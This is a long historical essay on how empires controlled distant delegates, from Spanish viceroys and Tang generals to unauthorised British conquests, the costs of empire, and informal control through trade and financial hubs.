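A distant governor is less likely to be caught stealing, because complaints and inspectors take longer to travel and the ruler knows less about local conditions. His post must therefore be worth more for the fear of losing it to deter him. A post near the capital may need to be worth only 200 to prevent a theft of 100, while the same post at the edge of the empire must be worth 1,000. Unless the ruler gets something else for his money, he would rather put up with the theft than spend that much to prevent it.

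A ruler could threaten a dishonest governor with a fine, F, as well as dismissal. Suppose the governor can gain 100 by cheating, his post is worth R to him, and the chance that he is caught is p. He then does at least as well by staying honest if p(R + F) is at least 100. But if p is 0.1 and R is 200, the fine has to be at least 800, and the governor may not have that much.

Another assumption of the model is that the ruler can dismiss anyone he catches, but a governor with an army may refuse to go. If the ruler can remove him only with probability q, the condition becomes pqR ≥ 100, and when q is close to zero, even perfect information does not help.

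### Spanish America and the right to disobey

In the sixteenth century, a royal order usually took at least three months to get from Spain to Mexico City and often twice as long to reach Lima. Most ships sailed in convoys, roughly once a year, so a viceroy who wrote home with a question might wait more than a year for the answer.

Castilian law let a governor suspend a royal order by declaring "I obey but do not comply" while he wrote to the king to explain why. In theory the king would never knowingly command an injustice, so a harmful order must have resulted from bad information.

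The Spanish crown struggled to enforce the New Laws of 1542 in its American colonies. The laws restricted the colonists' right to take tribute and labour from Indian communities, and stopped them from leaving that right to their heirs. In Mexico, the official sent to enforce the laws suspended the most unpopular ones after the colonists protested. In Peru, the viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcing them. The colonists rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, a half-brother of the conqueror Francisco Pizarro, and killed the viceroy in battle in 1546. By then the king had repealed the ban on inheritance. His envoy won Peru back in 1548, partly by offering pardons.

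The official who disobeyed had served the king better than the one who obeyed, though at the expense of the Indians. But a viceroy could also use the same formula to protect his friends, and the Crown could not easily tell from Spain why he had refused an order.

The Crown's main check was the *residencia*, a trial each official faced at the end of his term. A judge invited complaints from anyone the official had governed and could fine him or bar him from office. This fits the model because an official who is about to leave has little to lose from dismissal, so a fine has to deter him instead. However, the judge was another delegate far from Spain, often the official's own successor, and some judges took bribes. In the late seventeenth century the Crown also began selling many district governorships. Buyers recovered the price from the people they governed, often by forcing Indians to buy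 goods at inflated prices.

### An Lushan's revolt

China's Tang dynasty found it harder to remove its frontier commanders than to watch them. To let them respond quickly to raids, it gave them permanent professional armies in the early eighth century, and later control over local taxes and officials. At first, the court moved most of them every few years. In the 740s the chief minister, Li Linfu, favoured generals of foreign descent, who seemed safe because they had few allies at court.

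The Tang general An Lushan received his first frontier command in 742. By 751 he held three, with more than 150,000 troops. In December 755 he marched on the emperor. He took Luoyang, the second capital, in about a month and the main capital, Chang'an, the following summer.

Slow messages do little to explain An Lushan's revolt. News of it reached the emperor Xuanzong in about a week, and ministers had warned him beforehand that An Lushan would rebel. But the best troops were on the frontier, and An Lushan, whom Xuanzong would have had to dismiss, commanded many of them. In the model's terms, p was high and q was close to zero.

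The An Lushan rebellion in China lasted until 763. To end it, the Tang court pardoned several rebel generals and left them as governors in the north-east, where they kept the taxes and often passed their posts to their sons. The court had also called garrisons home from the west during the war, and Tibet took much of the land they had guarded. Rome's emperors also feared that victorious generals would turn their armies against them, and the Mongol khanates broke away under princes who had armies of their own.

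### Why did the Qing tax so little?

Later dynasties kept their officials weaker. The Qing (1644–1911) rarely faced a governor with his own army before the 1850s, but their officials could still steal. In *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2011), the economic historian Tuan-Hwee Sng argues that this risk forced the emperors to keep taxes low.

An emperor expects to collect taxes for decades, so he has reason not to ruin the people who pay them. An official who will soon move on has less reason to hold back. Suppose farmers revolt if they lose more than 30% of what they produce. Near the capital, officials dare to extort only 5%, so the emperor can take 25%. In a distant province, they extort 20%, so he can safely take only 10%, even though the farmers lose just as much.

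Sng compared regions of China and found that, after controlling for other regional differences, land tax per head and the number of counties per unit of area were significantly higher near Beijing than far away. He also reconstructed the state's tax revenue from 1650 to 1850. Over that period the population grew from under 150 million to over 400 million, but the state's ability to raise revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then shrank. This fits his claim that economic growth can weaken such a state, because a richer province gives officials more to steal. By one estimate he cites, corruption consumed 22 percent of China's farm output in 1873.

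The regional comparison fits the theory, but distance from Beijing may be a proxy for other things, such as the cost of moving taxes paid in grain. The area around Suzhou, far to the south, was notorious for its heavy taxes, but it had the Grand Canal to carry its grain north. A simpler explanation for the fall in revenue relative to population is that the Kangxi emperor promised in 1712 not to raise the head tax as the population grew, and his successors found that promise hard to break.

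Messages travelled far faster in Qing China than in the Spanish empire. In 1853, news that rebels had captured Wuchang, about 1,000 kilometres away, reached Beijing in 8 days. Sng's explanation therefore depends less on slow messages than on differences between regions. Officials had to adapt policy to local crops and incomes, and the emperor could not easily tell whether they were doing so or enriching themselves. The king of Spain had the same problem with his viceroys.

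Sng and Moriguchi compared Qing China with Japan, a much smaller country, under the Tokugawa shoguns. Japan taxed more per head and provided more local public goods. The shoguns' revenue kept up with population, while Qing revenue fell after 1750. Size may explain these differences, but Japanese lords also inherited their domains, which gave them a stake in the future that Chinese magistrates lacked.

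### The East India Company's private traders

The East India Company paid its junior clerks in Bengal £5 a year. To make up for the low pay, it let employees trade within Asia on their own account, while it kept the trade with Europe for itself. This saved on wages, and employees who traded for themselves learned which goods sold where. In the model, this private trade counts as theft that the Company allowed because preventing it would have cost more.

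The bargain worked badly once the employees had an army behind them. The Mughal emperor had exempted the Company's goods from customs duties in 1717, and employees used Company passes to move their own goods duty-free. After Plassey they pushed into Bengal's inland trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco. Mir Qasim, whom the Company had made nawab in 1760, complained that this trade was ruining his revenue. In 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed the employees' advantage, and the Company's council in Calcutta went to war with him. The directors banned the inland trade in early 1764, when the war was already under way.

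The Company won, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Seven years later it was short of money and had to ask the British government for a loan. Famine, military spending and high dividends had all contributed.

Parliament and the Company then tried to make the posts worth more. An act of 1773 gave the new governor-general £25,000 a year and barred senior officials from private trade and gifts. Lord Cornwallis, who took over in 1786, raised the pay of tax collectors and also stopped them from trading. These changes seem to have reduced corruption, but well-paid officials could still start wars. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large parts of India while the directors complained about the cost. The Company's debts rose steeply before the directors got him recalled.

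### What do the remedies cost?

Most of the methods rulers used to keep delegates loyal also made those delegates worse at their jobs.

| Remedy | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The Qing moved magistrates often and kept them out of their home provinces | Magistrates relied on local clerks, who knew the dialect and the tax records |
| Divided command | In 758 the Tang sent nine commanders against the rebels with no general in overall charge | The armies cooperated poorly and broke up in the spring of 759 |
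| Hostages | The Tokugawa shoguns kept lords' wives and heirs in Edo (now Tokyo) | Heirs grew up far from the domains they would govern, and two households were expensive |
| Inspectors | Tang emperors sent palace eunuchs to watch their generals | On a eunuch's report, Xuanzong executed two experienced generals early in An Lushan's revolt |

In the model, rotation also weakens the threat of dismissal, because a governor who must leave next year has less to lose than one who could stay for twenty years, unless dismissal would end his whole career. Hostages restrain only governors who care enough about them. An Lushan rebelled while his eldest son was living at court. The emperor had the son executed, which left the court with nothing to bargain with.

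Inspectors are also delegates, and Sng points out that an autocrat who sets up a new agency to watch the old ones must then watch the new agency himself. Relying on complaints from the people under an official avoids some of this problem. The Spanish *residencia* used such complaints, but only after the official's term had ended.

Anderson considers why three standard ways of controlling officials failed on imperial frontiers. Rulers could not screen every appointee, because they had many remote and unattractive posts to fill and few good candidates. They could not monitor officials closely with nineteenth-century transport. They could threaten punishment, but the public often sided with the disobedient officer, especially if he had won.

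### Conquests that nobody at home ordered

Governors and commanders can overextend an empire by conquering territory their rulers never asked for. A frontier commander tends to see a local threat or a chance of glory, while the government at home has to think about the budget and other great powers. As a general, Andrew Jackson seized Spanish Florida in 1818 without authorisation from the American government, but as president in 1836–37 he passed up a chance to annex Texas because he feared war with Mexico.

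Anderson opens his book with the conquest of Sind, in what is now Pakistan. Charles Napier, a general in the Company's service, took it in 1843 with about 3,000 men and without London's approval. The directors condemned him and called for its return, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, was privately appalled, but Britain kept it. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, defended Napier, so whether a conquest counts as unauthorised depends partly on whose permission matters. Anderson counts only the permission of leaders in the home capital.

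To find out how common this was, Anderson collected 258 cases from 1816 to 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by force or coercion and meant to keep it. He left out purchases, temporary occupations and failed attempts. He could establish who had ordered the seizure in 251 cases, and in 55 of those, or 22 percent, nobody in the capital had ordered it. Britain accounted for 20 of the 55, France for 19, Russia for 7, Germany and Japan for 4 each, and the United States for 1, the seizure of Florida.

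The true share could be higher, since leaders have reason to hide that they lost control. It could be lower, because a minister who privately encouraged a conquest may prefer to blame a general. The count also weights every acquisition equally, so Tahiti counts as much as Manchuria.

Rulers often kept territory they would not have chosen to take. Suppose a province costs 60 to conquer and 8 a year to hold, and yields 10 a year. The conquest would take thirty years to pay for itself, so a careful ruler would leave the province alone. But if a general has already spent the 60, the ruler gains 2 a year by keeping it. If holding it costs 12 instead, he loses 2 a year and should give it up, and Gilpin's rule would predict that he does.

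Anderson argues that public pressure and national honour often made it hard for governments to control distant governors. After an explorer annexed the Amur region without permission, Tsar Nicholas I said that Russia should never lower its flag where it had once raised it. Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families for his expedition into what became Rhodesia, so that London would feel obliged to rescue them if it failed. Appian noticed that Rome kept unprofitable provinces to avoid the dishonour of leaving.

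Governments refused to keep some of the territory taken without their permission, mostly when keeping it risked a war or a serious quarrel with another power. Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881 after occupying it for almost ten years. In Anderson's data, 9 percent of acquisitions that carried such a risk were unauthorised, compared with 32 percent of the others.

His figures do not show how many of the 55 acquisitions lost money. Singapore, which Stamford Raffles acquired without London's permission in 1819, became one of Britain's most valuable ports. The data are good evidence that delegates expanded empires on their own initiative, but weaker evidence that this expansion overextended the empires.

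### What did the telegraph change?

In 1850 officials in St Petersburg had to wait at least five months for a reply to a message sent to the Amur. Before the telegraph reached southern Africa, the British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach complained of his representative there, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." The representative soon started a war with the Zulu kingdom.

Anderson checked whether each territory had a station on the international telegraph network when the great power took it. His totals imply the following breakdown:

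| Telegraph station in the territory | Acquisitions | Without orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 120 | 45 | 38% |
| Yes | 131 | 10 | 8% |

The telegraph spread over time and reached nearby places sooner, so he controlled for the year and for distance from the capital. He also controlled for other factors, such as the power's political system and whether a wider war was going on. With these controls, the gap fell from 30 percentage points to 23 but remained significant. Distance itself had no detectable effect, which suggests it mattered mainly because it slowed communication.

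But territories with telegraph stations differed in other ways, some of which may have made officers more cautious. Anderson's data also include only territory that a power acquired. A general with a telegraph could ask permission first, and a minister could approve within days, so some conquests that would have been unauthorised may have been authorised instead. The European rush to divide Africa came after the telegraph had begun to spread along the continent's coasts.

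Officers also kept much of their advantage in information after the telegraph arrived. Lines reached coasts long before they reached the interior, and ministers still depended on officers at the frontier to tell them what was happening there. Officers could also ignore the orders they received. Thomas Bugeaud, who commanded French forces in Algeria, recommended burning instructions so as not to be tempted to read them.

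Faster communication does not help a government control an army that will not obey. In Anderson's last great-power case, Japanese officers invaded Manchuria in 1931, although Tokyo could contact them quickly. The cabinet opposed the invasion but could not stop it, and Japan kept Manchuria. The government fell within months of the invasion, and naval officers assassinated the next prime minister in May 1932.

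## Why did Britain not rule more of the world?

By 1900 Britain had steamships, a telegraph network and the world's largest navy, so distance hampered it less than it had hampered any earlier empire. Yet it governed only about a quarter of the world's people. It had lost thirteen colonies in North America and was struggling to subdue two small republics in South Africa. Its ministers had also turned down much territory that they could probably have taken.

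### Supplying an army across the Atlantic

When the American colonies rebelled in 1775, most of the British army's supplies had to come from Britain and Ireland. Boston was about 3,200 nautical miles away, according to *Why the British Lost the American Revolution*, and the voyage took at least six weeks. Seven companies contracted that year to ship a thousand tons of food a month, but usually delivered less.

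A soldier ate roughly two and a half pounds of food a day, so a thousand tons would feed about 30,000 men for a month if it all arrived in good condition. A general who ran short and wrote home for more would wait at least twelve weeks. Spoiled food caused the same delay. *The British Army's Transportation Problems* describes how the Treasury appointed an official at Cork in 1776 to inspect provisions before they sailed, and this delay may be why. Horses were an even bigger burden. A working horse eats about 25 pounds of hay and oats a day, so 4,000 horses eat as much by weight as 40,000 men.

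The army could save shipping by buying food and hay in America, but it controlled too little territory to buy much. Sir Henry Clinton, who commanded from 1778, has a reputation for caution because he kept his main force close to New York. Bowler's *Logistics and the Failure of the British Army in America, 1775-1783* (2015), a study of British government records first published in 1975, treats supply as a major weakness that earlier historians had missed. According to Researching the American Revolution's *A Book Review* (2017), Bowler argues that Clinton stayed near his base because he lacked the supplies for an offensive. Caution and lack of supplies are hard to separate as explanations, since a cautious general also wants larger reserves before he marches.

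Moving supplies inland was difficult too. The army had no transport corps and normally hired wagons from civilians, but Journal of the American Revolution's *Were There Really 1,500 British Wagons on the Road to Monmouth?* (2024) explains that it could not do this in Boston, where residents saw the soldiers as an occupying enemy. General William Howe had to ask the Treasury to buy him a wagon train in England, according to Journal of the American Revolution's *Francis Rush Clark’s Drawing “A Country Waggon”* (2015).

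Capturing cities in the American colonies achieved less than it would have in Europe. Curtis notes in *Why The British Army Lost the Revolutionary War* that the colonies had no centre like Paris or Berlin, so the British took New York and Philadelphia without ending the war. He also blames the defeat on the half-dozen rival departments that shared the running of the army.

Distance alone can't explain Britain's defeat in the American War of Independence, because Britain had conquered French Canada across the same ocean in 1760. The American colonists supplied Britain with troops, food and wagons for that campaign. But many of them fought against Britain in the War of Independence, and France joined them in 1778. In 1781 a French fleet cut off a British army at Yorktown, in Virginia, and forced it to surrender.

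### How few people governed India

Around 1900 the senior civil service in India had about a thousand members, almost all of them British, in a country of nearly 300 million people. They depended on far more Indian officials, and Indian princes governed more than a fifth of the population under British supervision.

Soldiers were also scarce. A post on History News Network counts 90,666 British troops in India in 1891, among 287 million people. Other counts put the garrison nearer 75,000. Historians of occupation often use a force ratio, the number of troops or police per 1,000 inhabitants. Using the higher count, the ratio for British troops was 0.3, and adding about 145,000 Indian soldiers raises it only to 0.8.

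The rebellion of 1857 showed how much this depended on Indian soldiers. Most of the Bengal army, the largest of the East India Company's three armies, mutinied or broke up, and Britain lost control of much of northern India. A force that included many Punjabi and Gurkha soldiers recaptured Delhi in September, before most of the reinforcements from Britain had arrived. The British government took over from the Company the next year and reorganised the garrison:

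| | British soldiers | Indian soldiers | Indian soldiers per British soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1857 | about 45,000 | about 230,000 | 5 |
| Mid-1860s | about 65,000 | about 130,000 | 2 |

The army also kept nearly all the artillery in British hands and recruited more heavily in Punjab and Nepal.

The new ratio of two Indian soldiers to each Briton made expansion more expensive. Before 1857, the Company could add three Indian soldiers. Afterwards, the government had to add two Indians and one Briton, which would cost two-thirds more if a British soldier cost three times as much as an Indian one. It also had to find that Briton in a country that did not conscript soldiers.

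Indian taxpayers paid for the garrison, including the British troops, and for suppressing the rebellion. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian critic of British rule and a member of Parliament, said that Britain had built its Indian empire "entirely with the money of India" (quoted in Daunton 2023). British governments would probably have thought much harder about keeping India if their own voters had been paying for it.

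### The South African War

The Boers, descendants of mostly Dutch settlers, had two independent republics north of Britain's Cape Colony. One of them, the Transvaal, had the world's richest goldfields. War between Britain and the republics broke out in October 1899, and the British government expected to spend about £10 million on it.

Britain spent more than £200 million on the Second Boer War. Britain and its colonies sent or raised almost 450,000 soldiers during the war, with about 250,000 in the field at its height. The Boer republics had roughly 250,000 Boer inhabitants, so there was then about one soldier for every Boer man, woman and child. If we also count the black majority, there were still well over 100 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, more than a hundred times the ratio in India.

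The British had captured both capitals by June 1900, but the Boers fought on as mounted guerrillas for nearly two years. To cut off their food and shelter, the army burned farms, strung blockhouses and barbed wire across the country, and moved civilians into camps. Disease and poor food killed about 28,000 Boers there, most of them children. At least 14,000 black Africans died in separate camps, and the true number was probably above 20,000. About 22,000 soldiers on the British side died, most from disease.

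Unlike in America, no enemy navy threatened the supply route. Britain could ship a huge army 6,000 nautical miles, but then had to feed it along a few railways that the guerrillas kept attacking. The war cost about £5 for every person in Britain and left few trained troops for a crisis anywhere else.

The Boers surrendered in May 1902 on a promise of eventual self-government. By 1907 Britain had restored it in both former republics, and a former Boer general, Louis Botha, led the Transvaal. Britain kept the territory within the empire but stopped trying to govern the Boers directly.

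### Did the empire pay?

In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), the economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tried to work out who gained from the empire between 1860 and 1912. Balachandran (1990) reports in *Imperialism*, a review of the book, that they put Britain's defence spending at just over £1 per inhabitant a year. Britain would have saved £0.63 of that by spending at French and German levels. They estimated the total cost of the empire at £0.71 a head for defence and subsidies, or £0.95 including cheap loans and other services to the colonies. The middle classes paid more than their share, while the upper classes, especially around London, received more than they paid.

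In *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914* (1988), Patrick O'Brien similarly argues that the empire was neither sufficient nor necessary for Britain's economic growth after 1846. By his figures, as reported in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Imperial Measurement* (2024), Britain spent more than twice as much per head on its military as France or Germany. Matching their spending would have allowed Britain to cut taxes by almost a quarter.

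Avner Offer disagreed in *The British Empire, 1870-1914* (1993). He found that British defence costs "compared well with those of France and Germany", and he criticised how Davis and Huttenback calculated investors' returns. He also thought the colonies' small contributions made sense if the empire worked like an alliance, whose members have different needs and so spend different amounts.

We can make a rough check by dividing each country's army and navy budget by its population:

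| Year | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | £0.74 | £0.57 | £0.26 |
| 1880 | £0.73 | £0.84 | £0.46 |
| 1890 | £0.84 | £0.97 | £0.58 |
| 1900 | £1.23 | £1.09 | £0.73 |

Britain spent more than twice as much per head as Germany in 1870, but not in the other three years, and France spent more than Britain in 1880 and 1890. Spending at the average of the French and German levels would have saved Britain about £0.20 a head across these four years, not £0.63. Four years is a small sample, but the figures fit Offer's account much better than O'Brien's.

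Budgets also understate what France and Germany spent, because both countries conscripted young men and paid them much less than they could have earned elsewhere. If 500,000 conscripts each lost £20 a year in wages, the cost would rise by £10 million, or about £0.20 for every German in 1890. The historian Paul Kennedy likewise objected that O'Brien did not compare like with like. Even without colonies, Britain would have needed a strong navy to protect the home islands and their food imports.

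The benefits are just as uncertain. The main estimates in *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas* (O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, 1998) come from the economic historian Michael Edelstein. He calculated that losing control of the empire would have cost Britain 1.6 to 4.3 percent of national income in 1870 and 4.9 to 6.5 percent in 1913. These are upper limits, because he assumed that people who made exports for the colonies would have found no other work. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think the gains from trade may have been as low as 2 percent.

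Davis and Huttenback's £0.95 a head comes to roughly 2 to 3 percent of national income, depending on the year. The empire therefore brought Britain a large net gain on Edelstein's figures for 1913 and roughly broke even on O'Brien's. This comparison leaves out the First World War, in which India alone sent about a million men overseas, and what the empire cost the people it ruled. Cain (1998), in *Was it Worth Having?*, thinks the debate has been too narrow and should also consider the empire's effects on British society and politics.

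The argument has since become political. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, used O'Brien's work to dispute the idea that colonialism made Britain rich. In a letter quoted in *Imperial Mismeasurement* (Lester, 2024), O'Brien, by then 91, complained that "these people" use old research "as if it is current". *Did the Empire Pay?* (Goldman, 2026) repeats the estimate that taxes could have fallen by almost a quarter, but does not mention Offer's objection.

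Even with a precise total, we could not tell whether Britain should have stopped earlier or gone further, because Gilpin's rule concerns only the next territory to be added. Ministers also lacked good accounts. In an 1859 letter printed with the House of Commons' *Expense of Military Defences in the Colonies*, the War Office complained that it had no "fixed and recognised principle" for deciding military spending in the colonies.

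### Sharing the seas, 1901 to 1907

In 1889 Britain adopted a rule that its navy should match the next two largest combined. Its naval spending rose from £13.8 million in 1890 to £29.2 million in 1900, but rivals were building ships too. The rule became much harder to meet once the United States, Japan and Germany joined France and Russia as naval powers.

In *The Weary Titan* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg studied how British officials responded. He found no single moment at which they weighed the whole empire's commitments against its resources. Each department watched its own indicators, such as trade figures or numbers of battleships, and adjusted piecemeal. The result was a large change in policy that ministers were reluctant to admit:

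- In 1901 Britain agreed that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America alone. It later withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the region and from Canada.
- In 1902 it made an alliance with Japan. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, had calculated that the two countries would have eleven battleships in East Asian waters against nine for France and Russia.
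- It settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

In 1905, just after Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet, the Royal Navy brought its battleships home from China. Britain could then concentrate on Germany.

The Treasury had pressed for savings, and in 1901 Hicks Beach, the chancellor of the exchequer, warned that spending was growing too fast. But Britain could have paid for more ships that year if its politicians had been willing to raise taxes in peacetime as far as they did in the First World War. The standard rate of income tax peaked at about 6 percent during the South African War and reached 30 percent in 1918.

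Britain kept all its major colonies in these years but gave up the ability to defend them all alone. This saved money but made its position in Asia depend on Japan's goodwill. Its alliance with Japan lapsed in 1923, and Japan captured Singapore in 1942.

### Unable or unwilling?

British ministers often said they did not want more territory. Benjamin Disraeli called the colonies "millstones round our necks" in 1852, and Goldman argues that from the 1820s Britain normally preferred trade to annexation. The empire kept growing anyway, sometimes because officers like Napier in Sind acted without orders, so we should judge the ministers' statements by their actions.

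Some of their refusals are convincing. In 1868 Britain sent about 13,000 soldiers into the Ethiopian highlands to free a group of hostages. They stormed the emperor's fortress, and he killed himself, but the army then went home. It could clearly reach Ethiopia, though nobody knows whether it could have held it. Britain also recognised the Transvaal's independence in 1852 because governing the Boers seemed more trouble than it was worth. (It annexed the republic in 1877 and withdrew again after a short war in 1881.)

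Britain later reversed other refusals. It declined Fiji in 1862 but accepted it in 1874. In 1883 it disowned an attempt by its colony of Queensland to annex eastern New Guinea, then took the south-east the following year as Germany moved into the north. Britain's capacity in New Guinea had hardly changed, but German competition had raised the cost of refusing. Suppose a territory yields 10 a year and costs 12 to govern, so annexing it loses 2. If a rival would otherwise take it and shut out British trade worth 5, refusing it loses 5.

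Refusals like these explain why Britain passed over particular territories, but it would still have struggled to rule a second country the size of India. China had about 400 million people in the late nineteenth century. At India's ratio of 0.8 soldiers per thousand people, Britain would have needed about 320,000 soldiers there. The rule of one British soldier for every two local ones would have required more than 100,000 British soldiers. The regular army had about 230,000 men in 1899, and a third of them were already in India. Britain would also have needed as much local help as it had in India, without a century of trade and alliances to build on.

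Conscription could have supplied the men to conquer China, but no government was willing to ask voters for it. Parliament introduced it only in 1916, when Britain was fighting for its own security.

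## Can a state dominate others without ruling them?

Britain gained trading rights, territory and money from China without governing it. After the First Opium War of 1839–42, China opened five ports to British merchants, gave up Hong Kong and paid 21 million silver dollars. A follow-up treaty kept most Chinese tariffs at around 5 percent. Chinese officials still collected the taxes and policed the country, so Britain did not need the 320,000 soldiers that ruling China might have required.

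Informal control can reach further than rule because the dominated state pays for its own police, courts and tax collectors. By Gilpin's rule, no state should annex a territory that yields 10 a year and costs 12 to govern. But if a treaty gives a foreign power 4 of the 10, and enforcing it with an occasional warship costs 1, that power gains 3 a year. It needs no garrison, so it can do the same in many places at once. However, local rulers still make the decisions, and they may act against the foreign power's wishes.

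### Unequal dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one state power over another without warships. Any government can stop trade at its own border, and a partner that would be hurt much more by this has reason to keep that government happy. Hirschman called this the influence effect. The economist Barry Eichengreen credits him with inventing what is now called geoeconomics, though few people noticed the book at the time.

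Suppose A and B trade 50 a year with each other, which is 5 percent of A's total trade and 50 percent of B's:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total trade | 1,000 | 100 |
| Trade with the other state | 50 (5%) | 50 (50%) |
| Part it could replace elsewhere | 45 | 10 |
| Trade lost after a break | 5 (0.5%) | 40 (40%) |

A break removes the same 50 from both, but B must find new buyers and suppliers for half of its trade. If we use lost trade as a rough measure of harm, B should accept any demand that costs it less than 40 and refuse any that costs more, which limits A's power.

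Trade shares alone do not determine who has power. If B could replace 48 of the 50, it would lose only 2, even though half its trade is with A. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang therefore built a measure that also accounts for how hard each kind of import is to replace. According to Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest.

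Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany. In 1938 it bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's trade. Bulgaria joined Germany's side in 1941, but trade was not its only reason. It also wanted its neighbours' land, and a German army was waiting across the Danube. Even after joining, Bulgaria refused to declare war on the Soviet Union.

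In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own earlier book for neglecting the forces that can undo dependence. The weaker state thinks about the relationship constantly, while the stronger one has many other concerns, so the weaker state may try harder to escape than the stronger one tries to stop it.

### Did Britain have an informal empire?

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson (1953) objected to judging British expansion by the colonies on the map, an argument related to the theory of collaborators that Robinson put forward nearly twenty years later. Britain annexed Natal, Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places, between 1841 and 1851, though historians had thought mid-Victorian governments indifferent to empire. Where Britain did not annex territory, it often used other means of control. It left the Boer republics independent for a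 time, for example, but kept them away from the sea so that they depended on British ports.

Gallagher and Robinson summed up British policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". By 1913 Britain had invested almost £4 billion abroad, more than half of it outside the empire and about a quarter of it in Latin America.

The historian D. C. M. Platt objected in articles from 1968 onwards that influence is not control. He thought British governments had mostly asked for equal treatment for their merchants and usually refused to rescue people who made bad loans. Latin Americans bought British goods because they were cheap and came with credit. Stanley and Barbara Stein replied in *D. C. M. Platt: The Anatomy of Autonomy* that he played down the influence of foreign merchant bankers. Platt accepted that these firms had acted as banks, but he saw this as necessary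 rather than sinister before commercial banks appeared.

This dispute is partly about words. In *Informal Empire*, Attard describes the central issue as whether imperial historians would accept a new concept of empire. A stricter test is whether Britain could make a government do something it would otherwise have refused.

Britain's ability to dominate Argentina without ruling it changed over time. In the 1840s Argentina's ruler, Juan Manuel de Rosas, closed the country's rivers to foreign ships. Britain and France blockaded Buenos Aires, but Britain gave up and accepted Argentine control of the rivers in 1849. Rosas fell in 1852 to a rival from a river province that wanted to trade directly with foreigners. Gallagher and Robinson themselves attribute his fall more to the attraction of British trade than to British intervention.

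British companies later built most of Argentina's railways, and the landowners who exported meat and grain grew rich. Gallagher and Robinson argue that Britain rarely needed to intervene after that, because people who lived off the trade defended it in local politics. That seems right, but it is hard to call this control if the landowners wanted the same policies anyway. Platt's account better fits the events of 1890, when Argentina could not pay its debts and nearly bankrupted Barings, a leading London bank. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, publicly declined to sort out Argentina's finances.

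The clearest case of control came in 1933. Britain bought nearly all of Argentina's chilled beef and had begun to favour producers within the empire. To keep its share of the market, Argentina cut tariffs on British goods and promised to treat British companies favourably, as Hirschman's argument implies it would. But the dependence did not last. Britain ran up large debts to Argentina for food during the Second World War, and in 1948 President Juan Perón bought the British-owned railways.

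A weakness of Gallagher and Robinson's thesis is that they can count both intervention and its absence as signs of informal empire. But they admit that Britain failed to stop the United States from protecting its industries with tariffs, and that British wars with China won few new customers.

### How informal control of Egypt turned into occupation

Egypt was formally part of the Ottoman Empire, but its ruler, the khedive Ismail, ran it himself. By 1876 he owed European lenders about £90 million and could not pay. His creditors and their governments then took over more and more of his finances:

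- In 1876 European commissioners began to collect revenue for the debt, and a British and a French controller supervised the budget.
- In 1878 Ismail accepted a British finance minister and a French minister of public works.
- In 1879 the government tried to save money by putting about 2,500 army officers on half pay, and some of them rioted. Ismail dismissed the European ministers, and Britain and France persuaded the Ottoman sultan to depose him.
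- In 1880 a new law gave creditors about half of Egypt's revenue.
- In 1881 Colonel Ahmed Urabi led a military revolt that forced the next khedive, Tawfiq, to replace his ministers.

A ruler under informal control has to satisfy both the foreign power and his own subjects. Suppose he collects 100 in revenue, his foreign creditors take 50, and he needs 60 to keep his army and officials loyal. He cannot satisfy both sides. Tawfiq kept paying the creditors and lost the loyalty of his army.

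In July 1882, after riots in Alexandria, British warships bombarded the city. About 30,000 British and Indian troops landed and defeated Urabi in September. Gallagher and Robinson describe the motives as confused. Ministers wanted to protect the Suez Canal and the bondholders, and to keep France out.

Britain meant to restore Tawfiq's government and leave. But the invasion had broken what was left of his authority, so British officials had to take charge of Egypt's defence and debts. The prime minister, William Gladstone, complained that "we are an Egyptian government". The last British troops left in 1956. Britain also lost out on territory in West Africa, because in 1884 the Foreign Office thought Britain's position in Egypt was too exposed for it to compete with other powers there.

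The United States got stuck in Haiti in a similar way, according to a review in the New Statesman (2013). It invaded in 1915, took over the country's finances and did not withdraw its marines until 1934. The Great Depression helped it leave, partly by separating the interests of holders of government debt from those of investors in businesses.

### Iran and the control of hubs

The United States trades very little with Iran, so on Hirschman's account it should have little power there. Yet it has badly damaged Iran's economy, because it can obstruct Iran's dealings with everyone else. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this power to hubs, the few central points through which most of a network's traffic passes.

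Hubs grow because they save effort. If 11,000 banks each linked separately to every other bank, they would need about 60 million links, but with a hub they need only 11,000. In 1973 a group of banks founded SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between them. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. Hardly any banks leave, because a bank that leaves must persuade its partners to leave too.

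A state with legal power over a hub can use it for surveillance, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give an international body that fights money laundering access to its records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, so it could hardly resist, and for years it secretly helped the Treasury trace terrorists' money.

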